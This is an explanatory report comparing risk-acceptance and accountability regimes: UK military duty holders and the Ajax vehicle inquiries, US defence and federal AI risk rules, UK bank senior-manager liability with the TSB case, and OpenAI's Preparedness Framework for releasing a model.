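The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk* (2017) requires a duty holder to be told of and accept any safety risk in a product that has not been formally assessed and declared tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A mine manager has no option to accept such a risk. The exception makes sense for a commander who needs a vehicle tomorrow and cannot wait a year for a better one. It cannot override the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which binds the ministry in Britain but did not apply in Afghanistan, where XV230 crashed.

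Prosecutors cannot charge the ministry under the 1974 Act, because it is part of the Crown, but they can charge the people who work for it. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210*, in the version that applied until November 2024, said that duty holders had a "personal Duty of Care" for everyone their operations affected. Duty holders do not always face the consequences, however. Three reservists died after a march in extreme heat in the Brecon Beacons in 2013, during selection for the special forces. HSE could only censure the ministry. The two soldiers who went before a court martial had planned and run the march, and the judge cleared them in 2018.

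The Ministry of Defence's AI rules, *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024), name a responsible person, the Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every major organisation in the ministry has nominated a senior leader to the post, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025).

### One risk from discovery to acceptance

Suppose a technician at an air station finds a fuel stain under a patrol aircraft, close to a hot pipe, and reports it. The station's engineers record the stain in the hazard log, the running list of known dangers.

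The engineers estimate that leaking fuel will catch fire once in a million flying hours, and that everyone on board would die. Someone who flies 400 hours a year has a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying this way in any year. HSE's limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, but it applies to all the risks of the job together. If the aircraft has five hazards of this size, the yearly chance of death is 1 in 500, twice the limit, even though each hazard would pass on its own. According to Ministry of Defence training slides (2019), a project safety committee sets the criteria for tolerability, working with the duty holders.

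New seals and insulation would nearly eliminate the leak at modest cost, so the risk is not as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) without them. Fitting them to the whole fleet will take a year. The stains appear only after mid-air refuelling, so the station commander, who is the delivery duty holder, bans it on training flights the same afternoon.

The ban would also shorten patrols abroad that protect troops. The station commander has no authority over those patrols, so the decision goes to the operating duty holder, who has the deployed aircraft repaired first. Until the repairs are done, crews may refuel only on patrols that protect troops, and only to three-quarters full, which tests suggest will cut the chance of a fire by 90%. A crew member's yearly risk from the leak falls to 1 in 25,000. The chief air engineer confirms that nothing more is practicable in the time available, and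 the other hazards on the aircraft are small enough to keep the total risk within the limit. The operating duty holder signs an acceptance that covers these patrols for three months.

If the money for the seals does not arrive, the operating duty holder cannot renew the signature, because a precaution the service could reasonably afford is still missing. The officer has to take the problem to the head of the service or stop the refuelling. If a technician finds a fresh stain on an aircraft that already has the new seals, the engineers have to reopen the entry, because the officer relied on an explanation that now looks wrong when accepting the risk.

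### Ajax and the assurances to ministers

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics makes for the British Army, which ordered 589. Soldiers who tested early vehicles complained of noise and vibration, and some had damaged hearing. The Ministry of Defence's own director of health, safety and environmental protection reviewed what had happened and found that the ministry had failed to act when expert advisers and soldiers raised concerns (Janes, 2021). The first reports arrived in December 2018. The ministry's research laboratory then advised that the vehicle's safety lacked independent assurance, because the assessment used the manufacturer's own calculations.

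A second inquiry, Sheldon's (2023) *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, found that rigid hierarchies had kept bad news from travelling upwards and that reports to senior levels were too optimistic. The Army had the same three levels of duty holder as the RAF, with its professional head, the Chief of the General Staff, at the top. The officers in that chain had the authority to act on the warnings, but some warnings never reached them.

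By 2025 the ministry believed it had solved the problems. Pollard (2026), the minister for defence readiness, told Parliament that the vehicle had met all the criteria for initial operating capability, the point at which the Army could begin to use it on operations, on 23 July, and that the Army had declared this on 15 September. Before announcing it in November, Luke Pollard asked for reassurance about safety. Jonathan Simcock, a specialist in large projects who later investigated, described the request as unusual. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, lists the people Pollard asked, as Simcock gave them:

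- the senior responsible owner, the official who ran the Ajax programme;
- the Commander of the Field Army, whose soldiers would use the vehicle;
- the Chief and the Deputy Chief of the General Staff;
- the National Armaments Director, who is responsible for buying equipment.

Pollard received written assurances from the Chief of the General Staff and the acting National Armaments Director, according to the UK Defence Journal. He told Army Technology they had said that objectively gathered evidence showed Ajax was "demonstrably safe to operate".

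About two weeks after the announcement, soldiers on Exercise Titan Storm, on Salisbury Plain, began reporting symptoms of noise and vibration injuries. The exercise stopped after eight days. Felstead puts the number of soldiers affected at 33, and it later rose to 35. Pollard said in a statement that he had paused the use of Ajax for training (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The soldiers with symptoms had been in 23 different vehicles, so one faulty vehicle could not account for them. *MoD planning 'phased approach' to Ajax restart* (Markson, 2026) reports that another soldier suffered vibration-related symptoms during a trial in December, and that the ministry halted the trials as well.

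The inquiries that followed disagreed on whether the assurances had been wrong. A ministerial review in January 2026 found that officials had been accurate in telling ministers that Ajax was safe to operate. But it also found that their advice did not reflect "the full breadth of known aggregated safety risk", particularly on vibration injuries (quoted in Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’*). An Army safety investigation found a combination of factors rather than a single cause. According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026), a panel of 51 independent experts then agreed with the Army investigators that the vehicle was safe when operated and maintained within the correct parameters, and made 41 recommendations.

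Simcock's review, published on 30 November 2026, was much harsher. He found that when the ministry declared the vehicles ready, their quality was well short of what real operations required, with many design and build faults that made them unreliable and hard to maintain. This helps to reconcile the findings, because a vehicle can be safe within its parameters and still injure its crew if poor build quality keeps taking it outside them. Someone who signs for the design and assumes good maintenance has accepted a smaller risk than the one soldiers face in a badly built vehicle.

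Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). He blamed optimism, poor communication and a failure to listen to soldiers. Sheldon had already described many of the faults, and they had persisted through a complete change of leadership. Simcock therefore attributed the problems more to culture and systems than to poor decisions by a few individuals.

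So far, the clearest personal consequence has been for the senior responsible owner, who left the post after the January review, as UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* reported. That official was responsible for delivering the programme and was not one of the commanders responsible for soldiers' safety. Asking five people had also blurred who was responsible for judging the risk, which the regime was supposed to make clear. The head of the Army was a duty holder whose job included knowing whether the risk was ALARP and tolerable, but the minister also asked programme and procurement officials, and most of the people he asked probably depended on the same reports. Ajax shows that naming a duty holder helps little if that person has poor information. It does not show that naming one is useless, since commanders and the minister could and did stop use of the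 vehicle within days of the injuries.

### Command over the activity and those at risk

A duty holder can sign for a risk with some credibility because they also control the activity. A station commander can ground an aircraft before its next flight, change the maintenance schedule or send a crew back for training. If the assessment turns out to be wrong, the commander can withdraw the acceptance and keep the aircraft on the ground, which largely ends the danger. The head of a project team that certifies an aircraft for others to fly has much less control.

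Most of the people at risk also belong to the signatory's own service. The commander knows many of them, may have flown the same aircraft, and will meet their families if something goes wrong. The people at risk have trained for dangerous work and can report faults, and their service gains from the activity that exposes them. Haddon-Cave also treated suitable and properly maintained equipment as part of what the nation owes its service personnel. None of this amounts to consent in the ordinary sense. A soldier ordered into an Ajax cannot choose another vehicle, and the Ajax inquiries suggest that soldiers could complain for years without much effect. But these ties and obligations give the signatory reasons to care about the decision that a distant manager may not have.

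Officers change posts every two or three years, but the Nimrod's flaws accumulated over two decades. A duty holder therefore often signs for decisions made long before taking the post, and may leave before the results are known. Duty holders also seldom control the whole budget. They are meant to refer problems they cannot resolve up the chain of command, but may worry that doing so repeatedly will make them look unable to cope.

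The arrangement works least well for people on the ground. RA 1210 includes them in the duty of care, but they are outside the chain of command, cannot report a fuel stain and usually do not know that an officer has accepted a risk on their behalf. In 1975 an RAF Vulcan bomber broke up over the town of Żabbar in Malta after a failed landing, killing five of the seven men on board and a woman on the ground.

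## US government rules on which official may accept which risk

A British duty holder accepts risks to people under their own command. In the US military, the officials who buy equipment accept its safety risks, and a matrix determines how senior the official must be. Civilian agencies follow separate rules for computer security and for their own use of AI.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

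MIL-STD-882E is the Defense Department's system safety standard. It covers hazards in the equipment the department buys, from vehicles to ships. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on a reference site about defence procurement, dates the standard to May 2012 and its latest amendment to September 2023. By 2024 a joint working group of the armed services had listed 62 gaps in it, in preparation for a possible MIL-STD-882F. The E version was still current in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of safety rules for a test centre, referred to it.

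Engineers first sort each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone. A catastrophic hazard could kill a person or disable them totally and permanently. A critical one could leave someone partly disabled for life or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one could keep an injured person off work for a day or more, and a negligible one for less than a day. Each category also has thresholds for environmental damage and financial loss.

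The engineers then estimate how likely the hazard is to cause an accident during the life of one item, such as one truck. The standard describes the probability levels in words and offers figures in an appendix. Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
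| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The program manager, who runs the purchase of one system, may accept Low and Medium risks. The program executive officer, who oversees several such programs, must sign for a Serious risk. Only the component acquisition executive, the top procurement official of a service such as the Army, may accept a High risk. The right official must sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard, so the rule protects test crews as well as the troops who later receive the equipment.

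AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes a passage of the standard that requires a representative of the users to formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The representative is a command or agency, not an individual soldier, and must be at the same level as the signatory. This gives the users' side a near-veto, but only before the signature. If accident reports later show that a hazard is worse than the engineers thought, someone has to accept the revised risk.

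The standard is looser than British law about how far a programme must reduce a risk before an official accepts it. The programme has to eliminate hazards where it can, and otherwise reduce their risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. The standard has no equivalent of British law's gross disproportion test.

### A falling ramp, before and after the fix

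Suppose a burst hydraulic hose could drop a new troop carrier's heavy rear ramp on a soldier standing behind the vehicle. The ramp could kill the soldier, so the hazard is Catastrophic. The engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance of such an accident during the life of one vehicle, so its probability is Occasional. Together these make the risk High, and the acquisition executive would have to accept it with the users' concurrence. A fleet of 500 vehicles would have 2.5 of these accidents on average.

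The programme adds a valve that closes when the hose bursts, which lowers the chance to 1 in 20,000. The ramp is as heavy as before, so the hazard is still catastrophic, but the probability is now Remote and the risk is Serious. The program executive officer can accept this risk, again with the users' concurrence. The whole fleet now has about a 1 in 40 chance of an accident.

If a mechanical catch then lowers the chance to 1 in 2 million per vehicle, the risk is Medium and the program manager can sign alone. The ramp can still kill a soldier, but the users no longer have a formal say.

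Which official may accept a risk depends heavily on its estimated probability. For a catastrophic hazard, the acquisition executive decides if the estimate is 1 in 900, but an official one rank lower decides if it is 1 in 1,100. The people who make the estimate often work for the programme or its contractor, both of which may prefer the decision to be made at the lower level.

The rules treat software differently because past failures are a poor guide to whether a particular function will fail. Engineers assess how much control the software has over the hazard. A function that could cause a death with no chance for anyone to intervene needs the most demanding analysis and testing. If a programme has not done this work, it must either pay for it or seek acceptance of a High risk. The rule makes it possible to identify who must sign without estimating the probability of failure, an estimate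 that frontier AI developers also lack. However, it measures the work done on the software rather than the remaining danger.

### The authorizing official for government computers

In federal computer security, one person, the authorizing official, signs off each system. The role comes from the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a guide that federal agencies must follow, written by NIST, the government's technical standards institute. CSF Tools' reference page *CA-6* lists the requirement as applying to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

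The official accepts the risk to the agency's operations and assets, and to individuals, other organisations and the nation. The evidence package contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports on which safeguards work, a schedule for fixing known weaknesses, and a summary. The official must also consult whoever oversees risk across the agency. A designated representative may analyse the package and choose how to respond to the risks, but NIST does not let the official delegate the decision to accept them.

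The official can attach conditions to an authorisation and normally sets an expiry date. The agency may drop the date if its monitoring is good enough to keep the official continuously informed. Accepted weaknesses stay on record, and staff watch for changes that would make them more dangerous.

Only government personnel may serve as authorizing officials, because NIST treats the role as an inherent government function. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) explains that federal law and policy require government staff, not contractors' employees, to perform such functions. The usual legal test is how closely a function bears on the public interest. An authorizing official commits the government to a risk that citizens may bear, for instance when an agency stores their tax records. A contractor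 could hardly judge that risk neutrally if its payment depended on the system going live. But the rule covers only the government's own systems, so an executive at a private AI company may still accept a risk to other organisations and the nation without breaking it.

### Agencies' own use of AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB memorandum M-25-21, 2025) tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose officials who answer for the project's results. MIL-STD-882E requires senior officials to accept the worst risks, whereas M-25-21 is meant to keep decisions from accumulating with them. Acceptance of AI risk is separate from computer security authorisation,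 so one tool may need both.

The main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used this way for certain purposes, such as diagnosing patients or identifying criminal suspects, is high-impact. The agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person accepting the risk, who signs the assessment. The reviewer can advise but cannot block the system. If the agency does not meet the requirements, it must stop using the AI.

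An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency normally publishes a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The officer is also supposed to promote AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

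M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and its safeguards do not bind the intelligence agencies. As of late June 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement for it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added contract requirements for language models. Later changes have come mainly from how agencies interpret the rules.

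In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact, provided an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objecting that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards. A system that isn't classified as high-impact needs no signed impact assessment, so the official who classifies it may matter more than the one who signs.

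Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, based on enquiries to 28 agencies, found that some had met the deadline, some had missed it, and some had reclassified systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. Waivers were rare, though the Department of Energy had one that excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review.

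The Department of Homeland Security has since gone further with a directive that took effect in September 2026. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that waivers require no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting duty should still apply when the officer waives an OMB safeguard, but it may not apply when the officer waives a ban that exists only in the department's directive.

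### What accident inquiries found

The presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that, as with Ajax, warnings had not reached the most senior officials. NASA has its own safety rules, but it too passed problems up through several ranks before a launch. It had placed a formal constraint on launches because seals in the booster rockets were eroding, but the booster project's manager waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior officials who reviewed Challenger's last flight before launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

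The commission also recommended that the flight commander or a representative attend the final review and take part in accepting the vehicle for flight, so that the people at risk would have a voice. Users' representatives have a similar role under MIL-STD-882E. But all of them can weigh only the hazards that engineers disclose, and a family living beside a test range has no military command to agree to the risk for it.

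The matrix assigns an official to sign for each hazard but nobody to sign for the total risk, which can grow even when the right official signs each time. In December 2025, a Navy review of the Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft with a history of fatal crashes, found that potentially catastrophic risks had gone unresolved for years and that the aircraft's cumulative risk had risen since it entered service.

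The probability estimates may be little better than opinion. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. If estimates for the troop carrier's ramp differed that widely, the acquisition executive would have to accept the risk at 1 in 200, but the program executive officer could accept it at 1 in 200,000. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that congressional auditors found agencies also struggling with early testing and continuous evaluation of AI, because the systems vary widely and can be hard to assess.

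Schedule pressure can also influence people who have the authority to say no. Foam from a fuel tank fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The investigation board concluded that pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 may have begun to influence NASA managers' decisions, including how they handled a foam strike on an earlier flight. A chief AI officer could face similar pressure over a late project, and might waive a required test on the grounds that it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. M-25-21 guards against this by requiring the officer to send OMB the justification and evidence for each waiver, but the officer can do so up to 30 days after granting it.

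## British banks and the personal liability of senior managers

The people who accept risk in the armed forces and in US agencies work for the state. Since 2016, Britain has also made named executives of private banks answerable for their part of the business. When a bank goes wrong, much of the harm falls on customers and taxpayers, who have no say in its decisions. Ten years of this regime should give some evidence on whether naming executives makes them more careful with risks that fall on other people.

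### How executives avoided blame

British taxpayers rescued several banks in the crisis of 2008, and a series of scandals followed. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and peers, to investigate. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), had as its first theme making individual responsibility a reality, especially at the top.

The commission found that senior bankers had relied on two excuses. The first was ignorance. Vella (2013), in *Five questions answered on the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standard’s report*, quotes the commission's remark that executives knew they "would not be punished for what they could not see", which gave them a reason not to look. The second, used by executives who had plainly known about a decision, was that everybody had agreed to it. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence",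 after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects stabbed the victim. Large banks make most decisions in committees, so executives could nearly always use this excuse.

It also tended to work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, acknowledged in its response that there had often been little realistic prospect of enforcement against senior individuals. By the time the commission reported, regulators had fined only one former executive of HBOS, a bank whose collapse had cost taxpayers billions.

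### From approval to sanction

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016. The FCA runs it jointly with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. The regime's upper tier covers senior managers, such as the chief executive and the heads of finance and operations, as well as the chairs of the board and its main committees. The lower tier, the Certification Regime, covers other staff whose work could do serious harm. The bank itself must certify every year that these people are fit for their jobs.

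A bank that wants to appoint a senior manager first checks that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and asks previous employers for references covering six years. It then applies to the regulators for approval. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the regulators received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and interviewed about 5% of candidates. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, but firms can withdraw an application before a decision, and they withdrew 98 that year. The regulators approve the person, and a senior manager who later accepts a large risk for the bank does not generally need their consent.

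Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the duties they answer for. The bank also draws up a map showing how everyone's responsibilities fit together. The regulators require certain responsibilities, including whistleblowing and the use of outside suppliers, to be assigned to a senior manager. Settling who is responsible before anything goes wrong is meant to prevent the Orient Express defence, in which managers say that everyone was responsible and so no one person can be blamed.

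Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and make sure it follows the rules. They may delegate work if they choose the right person and supervise them properly, but the Bank of England says delegation "must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior individuals". The standard concerns conduct, so a manager who took reasonable steps is not liable even if customers suffer badly.

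The regulators can fine, publicly censure or suspend a manager who fails to meet the required standards, or ban them from the industry. The bank can withhold unpaid bonuses and reclaim some it has already paid. Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision.

### The plan to make managers prove their innocence

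The commission wanted to go further, and in 2013 Parliament agreed. If regulators showed that a bank had broken a rule, the senior manager responsible for that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Employers prosecuted under health and safety law carry a similar burden of proof.

The Treasury dropped the plan in October 2015, less than five months before the regime began. It had decided to extend the regime from banks to almost all financial firms, many of them small, and considered the reversed burden of proof disproportionate for them. Banks had lobbied against the reversed burden, and some lawyers argued that it conflicted with the presumption of innocence. Parliament replaced the reversed burden with a "duty of responsibility", under which the regulator must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person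 in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said that the change affected the process and not the substance. That is probably right where a bank keeps good records, but when records are poor, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Under the reversed burden, a bank executive with no records would have been in the same position as the Coal Board in Edwards, whereas now the regulator has to prove its case without them.

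### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own system. TSB hired Carlos Abarca from Sabadell as its chief information officer. He had been chief executive of SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that would build and run the new system, so his job at TSB included supervising the company he used to run.

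The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), which sets out the case against him, lists his responsibilities. He designed and managed the migration and managed the relationship with SABIS. On the bank's risk register, he owned the risk that migration would cause "operational instability" and poor results for customers. But he and another senior manager shared responsibility for meeting the PRA's outsourcing rules, so a duty that became central to the case was split even under a regime built on individual responsibility.

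The move was due in November 2017. When the programme fell behind, Abarca played a key part in postponing it. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had already moved, and each had problems. In some cases testing had missed a defect, and recovery was too slow. SABIS relied on 85 suppliers of its own, with which TSB had no contracts. In October 2017 the chief risk officer warned the board in a monthly report that TSB still could not tell how much risk it ran through SABIS and those suppliers. In January 2018 the bank's risk staff warned that an April date would mean departing from principles the bank had adopted to keep the migration safe.

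On 5 April 2018, a little over two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to Abarca that a few tests were unfinished but that it was comfortable they would reveal no cause for concern. It also wrote that three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed they were ready, and that it expected the fourth to follow. SABIS had asked for these confirmations only the day before. Most came with caveats about outstanding work, and the PRA described them as partly statements of "good intention or expectation".

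The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds. On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. Its one paragraph on SABIS repeated the company's assurance and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The heads of the bank's other business areas signed attestations identical to his apart from that paragraph. The board's papers included a 972-page memo recommending the move, but not the letter from SABIS.

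TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but many customers could not reach their accounts online, by phone or through the app. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until 10 December to resolve them. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible by then.

In the PRA's view, Abarca relied too heavily on the letter. After the faults in the services that had moved early, he should have had TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest. He should have found out whether SABIS had tested its suppliers' assurances or merely collected them. He should also have asked for an updated confirmation before the board's decision on 18 April, because he knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote the letter. The last of those tests finished on 17 April, so SABIS could have reported results in a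 new letter rather than expectations.

The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his £777,356.86 income for the previous tax year. A 30% discount for settling early reduced this to £81,620, less than six weeks' income. The PRA saw no need to increase the fine for deterrence. TSB itself was fined £48.65 million, £29.75 million by the FCA and £18.9 million by the PRA. Without the same discount, the total would have been £69.5 million, according to the Bank of England. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

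Abarca did not take the final decision to migrate. The board had delegated it to one of its committees, which could authorise a team of executives to begin. Abarca advised the people who accepted the risk on whether SABIS was ready, and the PRA fined him for the quality of that advice. Punishing poor advice is useful, since the Nimrod and Ajax inquiries found that poor assurances had misled more senior people. But the fine came five years after the failure, and because Abarca settled, no tribunal ruled on how much checking is reasonable when a supplier says it is ready.

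### What managers say and what anyone has measured

The regime's best-known results come from a survey by the PRA itself, which reported in 2020 that 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the firms that responded thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime*, published earlier by the banks' trade body, UK Finance, called the introduction of the regime a massive but justifiable effort that had improved conversations about culture.

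Managers have obvious reasons to give their regulator this answer, and the PRA itself advised caution because it was surveying firms it regulates. Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. The question was also about the industry in general, so a manager could say yes without having changed anything.

The Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. In 2016, 58% agreed, and 66% did in 2019. This is better evidence than managers' opinions of themselves, because staff have less reason to flatter their bosses, but it is still opinion. The survey also covered more banks by 2019, which may partly explain the rise.

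The data on discipline and bonuses are less encouraging, or at least less clear. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts, or about one report a year for every 2,200 posts. Senior managers may have behaved very well, or their firms may have been reluctant to discipline or report them, and the PRA could not say what the right number would be. The PRA also found that firms had cut someone's bonus after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018. But the rules on bonuses are older than the regime, and the data did not show that the regime had any additional effect.

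Enforcement has been rare too. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its 2020 evaluation, when 16 were still open. Most of the completed cases concerned breaches of the older rules. Jones, a Reuters journalist, reported that year that the small number of sanctions had surprised lawyers. The first major case, in 2018, was against Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to unmask a whistleblower. The case concerned Staley's own actions, which are easier to establish than a failure to supervise.

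The PRA uses the regime mainly in day-to-day supervision, so the small number of cases does not prove that the regime has failed. In its letters to banks, the PRA increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with a particular problem. In an internal survey, about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. The regime seems to have made it easier to find the responsible person, but none of these figures measures whether customers and taxpayers have suffered less harm as a result.

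The effect of the senior managers regime on banks would be hard to measure. Banks faced new rules on capital and pay in the same decade, and they all entered the regime on the same day, so there are no banks outside it to compare them with. Most other financial firms joined only in December 2019, so a researcher could compare complaints or misconduct at the two groups in the years between, although their businesses differ considerably. The PRA's evaluation did not make this comparison.

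### Paperwork and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Firms complain mostly about the lower tier. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises the replies of 58 organisations and individuals to the government's July 2025 consultation on changing the regime. Large firms reported that annual certification meant thousands of assessments with no clear benefit, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority said certification maintains a sense of personal responsibility below the top managers.

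This complaint is about wasted effort, which is slightly different from the worry that liability makes managers defensive. There is little evidence on whether it does. The PRA heard that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with a critical reference, and that some might pick candidates who resembled their predecessors to get them approved easily, but it had no data to confirm or refute an effect on hiring. The TSB case does show that a bank can produce a great deal of documentation and still leave the most important letter out of the board's papers.

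The government and both regulators now want to halve the burden of the regime. A first set of changes, mostly to forms, deadlines and references, took effect in April 2026. An industry response, TheCityUK's *Our response to the HM Treasury, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential* (2025), argued that the proposals were not ambitious enough to cut costs by half.

The regulators published a larger package of proposals on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that it would abolish formal certification and, by the FCA's estimate, save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. Firms would only have to notify the regulators of some senior appointments that now need approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people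 could be appointed. The FCA accepts that it would have less information and fewer ways of preventing harm, and that this raises the risk. The changes could take effect in the second half of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

Senior managers would remain personally liable under all these plans. The regulators would check fewer people in advance and rely more on the threat of punishment afterwards, although nobody has shown how much that threat changes what managers do.

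## OpenAI and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, wrote its own rules on who may accept the risk of releasing a model, whereas British regulators require banks to record which senior manager is responsible for what. In September 2026, OpenAI applied its rules to GPT-6 Astra, which it judged able to break into well-protected software without human help.

### Who decides at OpenAI

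OpenAI's safety rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes known ways of causing disaster significantly more dangerous, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented way of causing disaster, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

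Before a release, staff report on what the model can do. If it has crossed a threshold, they also report on how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews these reports and makes a recommendation. Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive or a designee then makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse the decision.

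The advisory group therefore only advises. The chief executive or delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, whose decision is final within the group. Under Appendix B, leadership can decide without the group, so its members cannot delay a release by failing to agree. Staff may ask to see a summary of the group's recommendations, which makes it a little harder for leadership to overrule the group quietly.

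The board has real power over releases, but a release does not require its approval. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases. If the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead.

### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI promises not to deploy a High or Critical model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The advisory group considers what the model can do, how someone could cause harm with it, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards, on certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

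The framework sets no maximum acceptable probability of severe harm. Staff have to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework contains no pass marks, and OpenAI calls the framework's lists of possible safeguards illustrative. Even a full set of pass marks would not show how likely all the safeguards are to fail at once. HSE's tolerability limits are cruder, but anyone can check an estimate against them.

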